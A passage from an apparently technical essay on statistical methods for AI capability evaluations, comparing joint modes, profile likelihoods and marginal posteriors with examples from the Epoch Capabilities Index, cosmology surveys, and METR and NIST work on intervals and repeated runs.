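This peaks at s = 0.73. Half the gap is then log(73/27), and the whole gap is 1.99 logits, exactly twice the conditional estimate.

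The exponents show where the error comes from. There were 100 disagreements, but the profile counts them as 200 independent results, a success and a failure on each task. The two results on a task are not independent once the fit has used them to choose that task's difficulty.

On a task that B solves half the time, a gap of 0.99 logits means that A succeeds 73% of the time, and a gap of 1.99 logits means that A succeeds 88% of the time. More tasks would make the joint mode look more certain without correcting it, because both estimates depend only on the ratio of 73 to 27. With counts of 7,300 and 2,700, the joint mode is still 1.99, and the standard error of the conditional estimate falls to 0.02.

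Integrating over the difficulties with the same flat prior makes the estimate of the gap worse. As the range of a uniform prior on the difficulties widens, the marginal mode of the gap approaches 3.2 logits. Such a prior implies that nearly every task is either far too easy or far too hard for both systems, so 100 disagreements are surprising unless the gap between the systems is large. Integration accounts properly for uncertainty about the difficulties only if the prior describes them reasonably well.

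### More attempts, more systems and better priors

For small gaps, a short calculation gives the size of the exaggeration. If all the systems together make T attempts at each task, the joint mode inflates differences in ability by a factor of about

$$\frac{T}{T-1}$$

This is Neyman and Scott's factor with T in place of J. With two systems and one attempt each, T is 2 and the gap doubles. With two systems and eight attempts each, T is 16 and the gap is exaggerated by about 7%. With twenty systems and one attempt each, T is 20 and the exaggeration is about 5%.

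Repeating attempts is a less reliable remedy than testing more systems. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent once ability and difficulty are known, but a system that lacks one necessary skill may fail the same task eight times for the same reason. Results from other systems give more varied evidence about a task's difficulty, but a dangerous-capability evaluation may have only two or three systems worth comparing, and the tasks may be too sensitive to run on many others.

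A prior on difficulty helps by ruling out infinitely easy and infinitely hard tasks. Suppose the evaluation had 200 tasks, of which both systems solved 50 and neither solved another 50. If the difficulties have a normal prior centred midway between the two abilities, the joint mode of the gap is about 1.2 logits when the prior's standard deviation is 2, and 1.0 when it is 1. Forcing all difficulties to be equal gives 0.9. A moderate prior removes most of the error in this example, but the analyst has to know what standard deviation counts as moderate.

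Marginal maximum likelihood estimates this from the data. It assumes that the difficulties come from a common distribution, usually a normal one with unknown mean and spread. For each possible mean and spread it averages the likelihood of a task's results over all the difficulties the task might have:

$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \int p(y_i \mid c_A, c_B, d)\; p(d \mid \text{mean, spread})\; \mathrm{d}d$$

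Here y_i is both systems' results on task i. The software then maximises L over the abilities, the mean and the spread. The number of unknowns no longer grows with the number of tasks, so ordinary large-sample theory applies again. For the 200 tasks above, the method gives a spread of about half a logit and recovers the conditional estimate of 0.99.

Conditional maximum likelihood needs no assumption about how difficulties vary, but it depends on a cancellation that fails once tasks have unknown slopes of their own. Marginal maximum likelihood handles slopes and missing results, but it relies on the assumed distribution of difficulties. A single bell curve, for example, fits poorly if half the tasks are trivial exercises and half are research problems.

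### Why the joint mode makes skill areas look equal

Giving the difficulties a common distribution makes the model hierarchical, which means that some unknowns are drawn from a distribution whose parameters are also unknown. Evaluators often model skill areas the same way. For example, an AI system may have separate abilities in six areas of computer security, with few tasks in each. A hierarchical model assumes that these abilities are scattered around a common mean μ with a spread τ. The estimate for each area then moves toward the mean by an amount that depends on how noisy that area's results are and how much the areas seem to differ.

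The joint mode of such a model is useless. The prior contributes one factor for each area's ability c_k:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{6} \frac{1}{\tau}\, \exp\!\left(-\frac{(c_k - \mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

If all six abilities equal μ, every exponential is 1 and the product is 1/τ⁶, which grows without limit as τ goes to zero. Stan's *Hierarchical priors* describes the same growth for the coefficients of a regression.

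Suppose the six areas have separate estimates of −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.0 and 2.0 logits, each with a standard error of 0.6. Setting all six abilities equal makes the observed results about 1,400 times less probable than the separate estimates do. That reduction applies only once, but every halving of τ multiplies the prior density by 64, so two further halvings more than offset it. The joint "best fit" therefore has τ = 0 and gives every area an ability of zero, including the one estimated at 2.0. On a task of difficulty zero, the predicted success rate in that area is 50%.

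As τ falls, the plausible range of each ability around μ narrows in proportion, and the product of the six widths cancels the 1/τ⁶. With a flat prior on τ, integrating out the abilities and the mean gives a marginal posterior that peaks at τ = 0.82. At that value, the strong area's estimated ability is 1.3 logits, or a success rate of about 79%. A safety team would want to know about that area, which the joint mode does not show at all.

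No amount of data removes the peak at zero, because 1/τ⁶ eventually overwhelms any finite penalty. In *Hierarchical models not having a posterior mode*, a discussion on Stan's user forum, one contributor says that the data can exclude this peak only if there are a lot of data and a reasonable number of groups. Even then, the data can only create a second, lower peak at a sensible spread, where an optimiser may stop. In this kind of example, the second peak exists only if the observed variance between areas is at least four times the sampling variance. Here the ratio is 2.4, so an optimiser will move toward zero wherever it starts.

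### Boundary-avoiding priors and full sampling

Integrating out the group abilities removes the infinite peak, but the estimated spread can still be zero. Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015), in *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models*, simulated groups that differed in both intercept and slope, then maximised the likelihood with the group effects integrated out. Some estimates were degenerate, meaning that they put some spread at zero or made the intercepts and slopes perfectly correlated. With five groups of ten observations, 87% of the estimates were degenerate when the true spreads were 0.25, and 72% were when the true spreads were 1, as large as the noise. With ten groups, the figure remained above 40%. In such cases the likelihood is often nearly flat, with its highest point at the edge of the possible values.

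Their remedy is a boundary-avoiding prior, which is zero when the spread is zero and rises steadily from there. For a single spread τ, they recommend a gamma distribution with shape 2 and a rate close to zero, which in effect multiplies the density by τ. The mode is then never exactly zero, although it can be close when the data support a value near zero. When maximum likelihood would give zero, the new estimate is typically about one standard error above zero. The calculation takes no longer than maximum likelihood. In the example of six skill areas, this prior raises the estimated spread from 0.82 to 1.03 and the strong area's ability from 1.3 to 1.5 logits.

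Stan's guide offers the same gamma prior as a fix for the joint density, but the prior contributes a single factor of τ, which cancels only one of the six factors of 1/τ. The remaining 1/τ⁵ still grows without limit as τ approaches zero. The prior works only after the analyst has integrated out the group abilities.

Another drawback is that the estimated spread can no longer be zero, the value that would mean the areas are equal. The forum contributor thinks it reasonable to exclude zero only when real expertise supports the view that the groups differ. It seems safe to assume that an AI system's skills differ across areas, since exact equality would be a strange coincidence. Using a single best estimate of the spread also leaves out the uncertainty about it, so the intervals for the areas are too narrow.

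Full sampling avoids this because the posterior draws cover many values of the spread, τ. With a flat prior on τ, the strong area's ability has a posterior mean of about 1.4 logits and a standard deviation of about 0.7. That is a wide range, but the area is still probably well above the others. The draws take longer to compute, and somebody has to check that the sampler has explored the whole posterior. The prior on τ also matters a lot when there are only a few groups.

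### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a prominent test case, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each AI system, so people can compare systems that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes it on a scale that fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method. A system's expected score on a benchmark follows a Rasch-type curve with an extra slope:

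$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C_m is the system's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. They estimated all three jointly from 1,324 scores, covering 179 systems and 38 benchmarks. The fit minimised squared errors plus a penalty of strength 0.1 on the squares of the unknowns. In Bayesian terms, the resulting estimate is the joint mode under normally distributed noise and normal priors. For error bars, they moved one capability away from its best value until the loss rose by 5%. These error bars show how sharply the fit worsens but don't correspond to any stated probability.

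They also thought it likely that their joint fit somewhat overestimated the difficulties of the newest benchmarks, because few systems had good scores on them and so most of the data lay on the flat part of the curve. In the extreme case, where neither system solves a task, the joint mode estimates its difficulty as infinite.

Epoch AI has since changed the method. Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between systems. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the fit still estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, but now does so by sampling the full posterior. Epoch AI publishes the posterior mean with a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The model no longer uses the squared penalty. Capabilities and difficulties have flat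 priors between −50 and 50 on an internal scale, while slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors. Because the scale fixes the scores of two systems, those two have no intervals, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

The doubled gap therefore does not carry over to the main index. Epoch AI does not report a joint mode, and the number of difficulties grows with the number of benchmarks, not with the number of questions. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 systems. A benchmark score is usually an average over many questions, so it is far more informative than one pass or failure. (MMLU, a general-knowledge test, has about 16,000.)

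The older fit had a milder form of the problem because each AI system adds an unknown capability but, in the 2025 data, only about seven scores on average. By analogy with Neyman and Scott, the fitted capabilities would absorb about a seventh of the noise variance and make the benchmarks look more consistent than they are. Sampling accounts for this absorbed variance.

Capability, difficulty and slope are so strongly correlated that sampling with the standard settings needs about 12,000 draws per chain, and Epoch AI first runs a short pilot to learn the correlations. The noise model also cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI moves them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. It could do so because 99.9% corresponds to 6.9 logits and 99.99% to 9.2, and neither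 score was actually observed.

A single index also assumes one capability for every kind of task, and no fitting method can remove this limitation. A hierarchical model of skill areas makes the same assumption when the spread between areas is zero. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised systems may score low even if they are very capable in their own field. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that several Claude systems did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

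*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent reconstruction from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, replaces the single capability with four and predicts held-out scores much better. But only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs identified different sets of capabilities. The final version adds assumptions, including that new releases in a product line tend to improve on earlier ones. Four of its ten runs still reached a second solution that fitted the scores equally well but placed the human comparison groups differently.

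Epoch AI's own answer is to publish separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and these still use the older formula. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the mathematics and software engineering indices take benchmark difficulties and slopes from the Bayesian fit and re-estimate only the capabilities, by penalised least squares. The penalty is very light. With 264 systems and 59 benchmarks, a capability of 3 on the internal scale adds about as much to the objective as one prediction error of five percentage points.

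The cybersecurity index is the one closest to measuring a dangerous capability, and it depends most on joint fitting. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI adds 34 and first runs a separate joint fit of all capabilities, difficulties and slopes with the older method. To compute the 90% intervals, Epoch AI takes 200 bootstrap samples of the difficulties and slopes from that fit. It holds each sample fixed and re-estimates only the capabilities on ten resampled sets of scores, which makes 2,000 samples in all. The resampling does not correct any bias in the difficulties and slopes from the joint fit. Any such bias should be far smaller than a doubling, since these scores too are mostly averages, and it should be largest for benchmarks with scores from only a few systems.

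## Integrating out or maximising over nuisance parameters

Both ways of handling the task difficulties overstated the gap in ability between systems A and B. Maximising over the difficulties doubled the gap, and integrating over them with a very wide flat prior more than tripled it. Statisticians have long disagreed about which method to trust when the two conflict.

Cosmologists routinely run into the conflict. They may fit 20 unknowns at once, of which only a few describe the universe and the rest describe galaxies and measurement errors. The large survey teams have had to agree on rules for what to publish, and some have tested those rules on simulated data.

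### The case for integrating

If the nuisance parameter λ has a probability distribution, the rules of probability determine how to remove it. The probability that ψ lies in a given range is the total over every value λ might have, as in the table of lenient and strict graders. No one disputes this step, but people disagree about whether λ has a probability distribution at all, because that requires a prior.

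An analyst who accepts a prior gets a result that accounts for every plausible value of λ. The result is also a probability distribution, so the analyst can use it to calculate, for example, how likely a success rate is to exceed 10%.

A profile is not a probability distribution, although an analyst can rescale it to unit area and treat it as one. Kerscher and Weller worked out what this implies. The rescaled profile is the marginal posterior of a different model, whose prior fixes λ, for each value of ψ, at exactly the value that best fits the data. They know of no physical effect that would force λ to behave this way. (They concede that the comparison is hardly fair to classical statisticians, who do not assign probabilities to parameters in the first place.)

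They also adapt an example from Berger, Liseo and Wolpert that shows how much damage the best-fit assumption can do. Suppose a measurement x estimates ψ with a standard error of 1. Another measurement, y, estimates λ with a standard error of exp(−ψ²/2), so it is extremely precise if ψ is large. The likelihood is

$$L(\psi,\lambda) \propto e^{-(x-\psi)^2/2}\; e^{\psi^2/2}\, \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(y-\lambda)^2 e^{\psi^2}\right)$$

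For any ψ, the best fit is λ = y, which makes the last factor 1. The terms in ψ² then cancel, and the profile is proportional to exp(xψ). If x = 1, the profile keeps rising as ψ increases, so the best estimate of ψ is infinite.

y gives no information about ψ unless λ is known. Maximising over λ sets it equal to y, and the perfect match then counts as evidence that y is very precise, which favours a large ψ. Integrating over λ with a flat prior multiplies the profile by the width exp(−ψ²/2) and leaves a normal curve centred on x, as we would expect.

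Critics of the example objected that no real measurement has unlimited precision, so Kerscher and Weller added a minimum error to y. When that error was small, the profile still peaked at the edge of the allowed range.

### The case for maximising

Classical statisticians apply the maximisation to the likelihood alone, which gives the profile likelihood:

$$L_p(\psi) = \max_{\lambda}\; p(y \mid \psi, \lambda)$$

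An approximate 95% confidence interval contains every ψ at which the logarithm of this curve is within 1.92 of its maximum. For the two-stage task, with 3 successes in 5 attempts at the first stage and 1 in 5 at the second, the interval for overall success runs from 0.7% to 45%. Integrating with uniform priors gives a 95% credible interval from 2% to 43%. The upper ends, which matter most for safety, nearly agree, but the lower ends differ by a factor of about three.

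The profile likelihood needs no prior and, like the maximum likelihood estimate, does not depend on how the analyst parameterises the model. A Bayesian can also get consistent results across parameterisations by transforming the prior to match. But analysts often choose a flat prior because they have no better idea, and a prior that is flat in one parameterisation is generally not flat in another.

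The choice of prior affects real results. *KiDS-1000 Methodology* (2020) describes the methods of the Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS), which maps matter by how its gravity distorts images of distant galaxies. The survey's main result, S₈, measures how strongly matter clumps together. In a simulated analysis with the same data, replacing a flat prior on S₈ with a flat prior on the logarithm of a related quantity narrowed the 68% interval for S₈ by 16%. In two earlier surveys, the prior almost entirely determined the width of the marginal posterior for the density of matter.

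A marginal posterior can even give a limit on a parameter that the data do not constrain. *PROSPECT* (2023) fits a theory in which some dark matter turns into radiation. The theory's three extra parameters describe how much dark matter changes, when, and how abruptly. For any value of one parameter, adjusting the other two can recover the standard theory, so each parameter's profile likelihood is flat. The marginal posteriors still give upper limits, which come entirely from the volume of parameter space in which the other two parameters fit the data.

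Maximising also relies on assumptions. If an experiment were repeated many times, a stated share of its confidence intervals should contain the true value. The 1.92 rule achieves this for large samples, but ten attempts at a task is a small sample. Herold, Ferreira and Heinrich (2024), in *Profile Likelihoods in Cosmology*, used simulated data to check whether the rule was reliable for measurements from the Planck satellite. It appeared to be reliable for the standard theory, but it needed a correction for the mass of neutrinos, which cannot be negative. Its assumptions seemed to fail when the behaviour of dark energy was a free parameter. The profile in that case still looked like the parabola that the rule requires, so a parabolic profile doesn't guarantee that the rule is reliable.

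Herold and colleagues also list "fine-tuning" as a shortcoming of profiling. In a profile, a good fit counts in full even if it requires the nuisance parameters to take very particular values. Integration gives such a fit little weight because it occupies little of the prior volume. Whether this is an advantage depends on whether the prior volume is meaningful.

### Early dark energy

A debate about how fast the universe is expanding depends on this question. Measurements of nearby stars and supernovae give a rate of about 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec, while the standard theory, fitted to light from the early universe, gives about 68. Some physicists have proposed that an extra ingredient, early dark energy, briefly sped up the expansion of the young universe.

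The proposal adds three parameters: the ingredient's maximum share of the total energy, the time when it faded, and its starting state. The last two hardly matter when the share is close to zero, so the volume effect described earlier pulls the share's marginal posterior toward zero.

*New constraint on Early Dark Energy from Planck and BOSS data* (2021) tested for the effect in two ways. It first repeated the fit over a grid of fixed values for the time and starting state, and found that the data allowed larger shares. It then computed a profile likelihood, which favored a considerably larger share than the marginal posterior did.

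Poulin, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of ACT DR6 and DESI DR2 for Early Dark Energy*, repeated the comparison with newer data:

| | Share of early dark energy | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Integrating | Below 0.109 (95% limit) | 69.7 (+0.6, −1.3) |
| Maximising | 0.09 ± 0.03 | 71.0 ± 1.1 |

A reader who saw only the first row would conclude there was no sign of early dark energy. The second row suggests a detection at about 2.5 standard deviations. Poulin and colleagues prefer the profile as a guide to "the true constraining power of the data likelihoods".

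Their own figures give reason for some caution. Adding early dark energy lowered χ², a measure of misfit, by 7.0, but it also added three free parameters. Under Akaike's criterion, a common correction for extra parameters, each one takes two units off the improvement, which leaves only 1.0. The evidence looks much stronger if one counts only the share as a free parameter and ignores the other two, because the improvement is then 5.0.

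Not everyone accepts that volume causes the disagreement. *Observational constraints on early dark energy* (2023) examined an older combination of data and averaged the likelihood at each share instead of maximising it. The average fell steadily as the share rose, much like the marginal posterior, and the paper concludes that the data caused the limit. This is useful evidence, but an average can hide a small region of good fits among many mediocre ones, and the other side says it has found such a region.

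Better statistics cannot settle the argument, because the right choice depends on whether a physicist has a reason to expect the required time and starting state. A physicist who has one should not penalise those values for being a small part of an arbitrary range. Otherwise the penalty is appropriate, although its size still depends on the width of the range.

### Curved posteriors and supernovae

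The two methods can also disagree because the posterior is curved. In Kerscher and Weller's banana-shaped example, the profile follows only the higher of the two arms. When they added a little noise to the posterior, the best fit jumped from one arm to the other and back as the quantity of interest changed. So small irregularities in data can produce large changes in the nuisance values the profile uses.

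Kerscher and Weller found the same jumps in real data on Type Ia supernovae. These exploding stars all reach nearly the same peak brightness, so astronomers can work out their distance from how bright they appear. Kerscher and Weller used 1,590 of the 1,701 measurements in the Pantheon+ collection, leaving out supernovae closer than a minimum distance, and fitted three versions of the standard theory with flat priors.

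One version allowed space to be curved. Another kept space flat but let w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density, differ from the standard value of −1. In both, the profiles and marginal posteriors almost coincided, apart from a small shift in the matter density.

The third version allowed both changes, and the two methods gave different results. The marginal posterior for the density of dark energy was skewed but had almost no weight below 0.2, while the profile was nearly flat from 0.4 to beyond 1.0. For w, the profile gave little more than an upper limit of about −0.5. The two methods still agreed about the expansion rate, which the data determine well in every version.

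Kerscher and Weller recommend reporting the marginal posterior. They argue that it remains stable when the volume changes, uses both arms of a curved posterior, and localises parameters for which the profile gives only a bound. They think that accepting a result only when both methods agree would be too conservative.

Their case against the jumps is convincing, since a summary should not ignore half of the good fits. Their argument from tighter localisation is weaker, because the comparison has no independent value for the true density of dark energy, so a narrower curve is not necessarily more accurate. A nearly flat profile correctly shows that many densities can fit the data about equally well.

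### What the survey teams publish

In 2020, KiDS made the joint mode its headline estimate. Its team had noticed that in simulations the marginal posteriors of two important parameters peaked far from the true values, which lay outside the 68% intervals. The joint mode was close to the true values.

A joint mode needs an interval, and the usual one for a marginal posterior may not contain it. The team therefore devised the "projected joint highest posterior density" interval. *KiDS-1000 Methodology* gives the procedure:

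1. Sort the posterior draws by their joint density, with the highest first.
2. Go down the list, keeping track of the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest so far.
3. At each step, calculate how much of the marginal posterior lies between those two values.
4. Stop when the amount reaches 68%, and report the two values.

This interval always includes the joint mode, provided the search has found that mode. For a joint Gaussian posterior, it matches the ordinary 68% interval. The joint density determines only the interval's position. The interval still holds 68% of the marginal probability, so it is a credible interval and depends on the prior.

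The main drawback is that the procedure usually stops after tens of draws, out of more than 10,000, so its endpoints vary from run to run by about 10% even in a Gaussian test. *KiDS-Legacy* (2025), the survey's final analysis, reports only 18 draws for one version of the S₈ estimate and 6 for another.

The Dark Energy Survey, a similar project, used the mean of the marginal posterior as its headline estimate. When the two teams analysed their data together in *DES Y3 + KiDS-1000* (2023), they found that the joint mode is hard to locate, the mean can be far from that mode when the posterior is skewed, and the marginal mode depends on how the analyst smooths the draws. They published all three for S₈.

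Tests on simulated data do not settle which is best. *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (2023), from a third survey, reports that the marginal mode of S₈ missed the true value by 0.48 standard deviations and the joint mode by 0.02. Such tests can favor the joint mode by design, because the likelihood peaks exactly at the true values when the simulated data contain no noise. KiDS reached the same conclusions with noisy simulations, but these also used one set of true values, and a credible interval has its stated coverage on average over the whole prior, not necessarily for each set of values. The Rasch example also showed that, with one unknown difficulty per task, the joint mode can be badly wrong however much data there is.

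The Hyper Suprime-Cam team chose the marginal mode despite the test result, because it was more stable. KiDS has since switched to the marginal mode too, and *KiDS-Legacy* reports it as the headline value, with the mean and joint mode beside it. For S₈, the marginal mode is 0.815, the mean is 0.813 and the joint mode is 0.811. The uncertainty is about 0.018, so the choice hardly matters in this case.

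The Dark Energy Survey's final analysis gives the mean, a 68% interval, and the joint mode in brackets. The methods paper in the series *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) explains that the best draw in a sample is a poor estimate of the joint mode. The team therefore starts an optimiser from each of the 20 best draws and keeps the result with the highest posterior density.

The main results paper of *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) adds a rule that the team adopted before seeing its results. The team takes the joint mode from the real data, simulates noise-free data with those values as the truth, and repeats the analysis. If the posterior mean for a parameter differs from its true value by more than one standard deviation, the team does not present that parameter as a key result in the abstract or summary tables, and any plot of it must show the joint mode and discuss the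 effect. No main parameter exceeded this threshold, though S₈ came close in the most flexible model, with a difference of 0.83 standard deviations.

One result from that flexible model shows why the bracketed number is useful. The mean of w was −1.13 and the joint mode was −0.89, on opposite sides of the standard value of −1. The 68% interval ran from −1.32 to −0.89, so the joint mode was at its upper edge. The mean and joint mode differed by about 1.1 standard deviations, while the simulation had predicted a shift of about 0.6 from volume alone. Part of the remainder may be noise in the search for the joint mode. After submission, the team found a software fault that had moved the posterior means by less than 0.02 standard deviations but affected the joint modes more.

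Teams that study new physics now often also compute a full profile likelihood. *CMB constraints on dark matter-proton scattering* (2026) does so because part of its likelihood is flat, and in that region a Bayesian analysis reproduces the prior volume.

### How to read a gap

When the profile likelihood and the marginal posterior disagree, the data alone do not determine the result. The prior or the shape of the model is also affecting it, and the form of the disagreement suggests which. A flat profile with a peaked marginal posterior suggests that the prior is responsible. If the profile peaks away from zero but the marginal posterior is concentrated at zero, as with early dark energy, the better fits require particular nuisance values. Sudden jumps in the best-fit nuisance values suggest that there are separate groups of good fits, which no single number describes well.

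Analysts can then look for the parameter responsible by fixing the nuisance parameters in turn. In the Dark Energy Survey's simulations, fixing the parameters with narrow, well-founded priors made little difference. Fixing the neutrino mass and the parameters that relate galaxies to matter, all of which had flat priors, moved the posterior means closer to their true values.

One option is to fix such a parameter. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (2026), a later analysis from the same survey, sets the neutrino mass to 0.06 electronvolts, about the smallest total mass that other experiments allow, partly to reduce volume effects. This makes the gap smaller, but the published interval no longer includes any uncertainty about the mass.

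Agreement between the methods is reassuring but does not prove that the answer is right. *How Theory-Informed Priors Affect DESI Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) argues that profiles and flat-prior posteriors share a weakness, because extra parameters can improve a fit by following noise. In all three combinations of data tested, replacing the flat priors with priors derived from physical theories weakened the evidence that dark energy changes over time.

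In the two-stage task, the marginal mode was lower than the joint mode because more pairs of stage rates produce a low overall rate than a high one. Whether those pairs deserve equal weight depends on the AI system, and we cannot determine it from ten attempts. Evidence from similar systems or more attempts at each stage could help.

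## Averaging over runs, tasks and task populations

More attempts would narrow the range of plausible stage rates in the two-stage task, but they would not reduce the differences in how hard computer networks are to break into. If an AI system gets through one company's defences nine times in ten and another's one time in ten, that difference remains however precisely evaluators measure it. Analysts use similar-looking integrals to average over stage rates they don't know and over real differences between networks, but only the first integral represents uncertainty that more attempts would reduce.

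### Ignorance and variation

Take the Rasch model again, with an AI system of ability c, and suppose that the difficulties d of some kind of task follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The system's success rate on tasks of this kind is

$$\theta = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c-d)}}\; p(d \mid m, s)\, \mathrm{d}d$$

An analyst who knew c, m and s exactly would still have to compute this integral, because "success rate on tasks of this kind" means an average over tasks. The spread s is therefore part of the quantity being estimated. In practice the analyst has only a posterior for c, m and s, and must also integrate over that posterior to account for uncertainty about their values.

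For each posterior draw of c, m and s, the analyst averages the success probability over many simulated difficulties. These averages are draws of θ, and their spread gives its credible interval.

Suppose c equals m and s is 1.5 logits. The system then solves half of such tasks on average, but its chance of success ranges from 5% to 95% across the central 95% of tasks. Testing thousands more tasks would shrink the credible interval for the average almost to a point, but wouldn't narrow the 5% to 95% range, because that range describes how much tasks vary. Reporting it as the uncertainty in the average success rate would make a precise estimate look very imprecise.

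Ignorance and variation combine into a single probability when only one attempt at one task matters, but they need to be distinguished when there are several tasks. Suppose evaluators put the chance of success at 50% for each of ten harmful tasks. They may be fairly sure that the system can do about five of them, or they may have no idea whether it can do all ten or none. In the second case, further testing could completely change the decision.

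The human completion times in METR's data involve both ignorance and variation. Evaluators know only imperfectly how long each task takes people. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that taking the failed ones into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Timing more people would reduce this ignorance but not the variation, because two tasks that both take people exactly two hours can still differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system.

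### These tasks, new tasks and a typical task

Let pᵢ be the probability that the system solves task i on a single attempt. "The success rate" could then mean any of the following:

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Success on these tasks | The average of pᵢ over the N tasks in the test |
| Success on new tasks of the same kind | The average of p over the population the tasks came from |
| Success on a typical task | The value of p for a task of median difficulty |

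A system's average success rate on new tasks can differ greatly from its success rate on a typical task. If a system solves 70% of the tasks in a population with 95% probability and the rest with 5% probability, it will succeed on 68% of new tasks on average, even though its success rate on a typical task is 95%.

Success on these tasks and success on new tasks usually have the same best estimate, the average score, but need different intervals. Suppose the system attempts each of N tasks K times. Write V for the variance of pᵢ between tasks and W for the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which measures how inconsistent the system is on a single task. The squared standard errors are

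$$\text{these tasks: } \frac{W}{NK} \qquad\qquad \text{new tasks: } \frac{1}{N}\left(V + \frac{W}{K}\right)$$

More runs eventually remove all the error in an estimate for these tasks, but they cannot reduce the error for new tasks below V/N, because the choice of tasks was also random.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest realistic values. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that the system always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have success probabilities of one half, V is 1/6 and W is 1/12. With 30 such tasks, the approximate 95% intervals around an average of 50% are:

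| Runs per task | These tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 10 points | ± 18 points |
| 6 | ± 4 points | ± 15 points |
| 60 | ± 1 point | ± 15 points |

Going from six runs to 60 multiplies the cost by ten and barely changes what the evaluators know about new tasks.

### NIST's comparison of intervals

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) set out this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. They call success on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and success on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". They tested 22 AI systems on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in many languages).

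NIST compared several ways to compute an interval. The simplest divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Another, which NIST calls regression-free, also averages the scores but uses repeated trials on each question. The most elaborate uses generalized linear mixed models, which are related to the Rasch model and in which question difficulties come from a common distribution.

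On GPQA-Diamond the methods gave similar point estimates, and their intervals differed as expected from the formulas above. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the simple method's intervals were much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because they include variation from the choice of questions even though the questions are fixed. The same intervals were valid for generalized accuracy. Repeated trials narrowed them somewhat, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Some pairs of systems differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

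The mixed model's narrower intervals depend on its extra assumptions, and NIST claims this advantage only for well-specified models. The model does give evaluators some ways to check those assumptions.

Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks had the same average score, roughly 83%, across a set of systems. One consists of word problems about small tables, and the other asks whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table problems varied less between runs than results on the logic questions, but more between questions. An evaluator with money for extra runs should therefore spend it on the logic questions, while for the table problems it would be better to write new questions.

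Another result is relevant to METR's use of human time. The difficulty labels that question writers gave the GPQA-Diamond questions were only weakly related to the difficulties the model estimated from the AI systems' answers. People and AI systems may find different questions hard, or the writers may have misjudged their own questions.

A dangerous-capability evaluation is nearly always about generalized accuracy, because the concern is what the system can do beyond the test tasks. Benchmark accuracy is enough for narrower purposes, such as checking whether a software change lowered a system's score on the same tasks.

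### Repeated runs of the same task

GPT-5's results also show how little information a repeated run can add. About two-thirds of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours gave the same result on all six runs. If every task had a 50% chance of success on each run, and the runs were independent, only about 3% would do so.

Nguyen and Fithian checked this across METR's data. If every run were independent and succeeded with the probability that a curve in human time predicts, about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures. The observed share was 83%.

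This can happen even if the runs don't influence each other. If evaluators knew the system's true probability of success on a particular task, they would learn nothing about the next run from the previous one. But they don't know it, and they can predict it only roughly from the time humans take on the task. A first success therefore suggests that the task suits the system and that the next run will probably succeed too.

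Statisticians describe the effect with a correlation ρ between runs of the same task. In estimating an average over new tasks, K runs on one task are worth about

$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

runs on separate tasks. In the simplified GPT-5 example, ρ is V divided by V + W, or 2/3, so six runs are worth about 1.4. An analyst who treats 180 runs on 30 tasks as 180 independent results gets an interval of ± 7 points. This is about half as wide as it should be for new tasks, and nearly twice as wide as it should be for these tasks.

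Nguyen and Fithian allow for the correlation by drawing the success probability for each pair of system and task from a beta distribution. Its mean depends on the system's ability and the task's difficulty, and the correlation parameter sets its spread. Pairs with many runs then influence the fit less than they would if the runs were treated as independent. METR (2026) tried a similar correction with an assumed correlation of 0.1, at which eight runs count as about 4.7 independent runs. METR's published intervals already allow for repeated runs, because its bootstrap resamples whole tasks.

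The correlation matters for safety because an attacker can try again. If the system had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt at every task, it would succeed at least once in ten attempts on 99.9% of tasks. If a third of the tasks are impossible for it, that figure falls to about two-thirds. However, six failures in a row do not show that a task is impossible, because a system with a 39% success rate would still fail six times in a row about one time in twenty.

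### Typical and random tasks at the 80% horizon

A time horizon at 80% reliability can refer to a typical task or to a random one. For a typical task, it is the length at which the system has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length. For a random task, it is the length at which the system solves 80% of attempts across all tasks of that length, easy and hard together.

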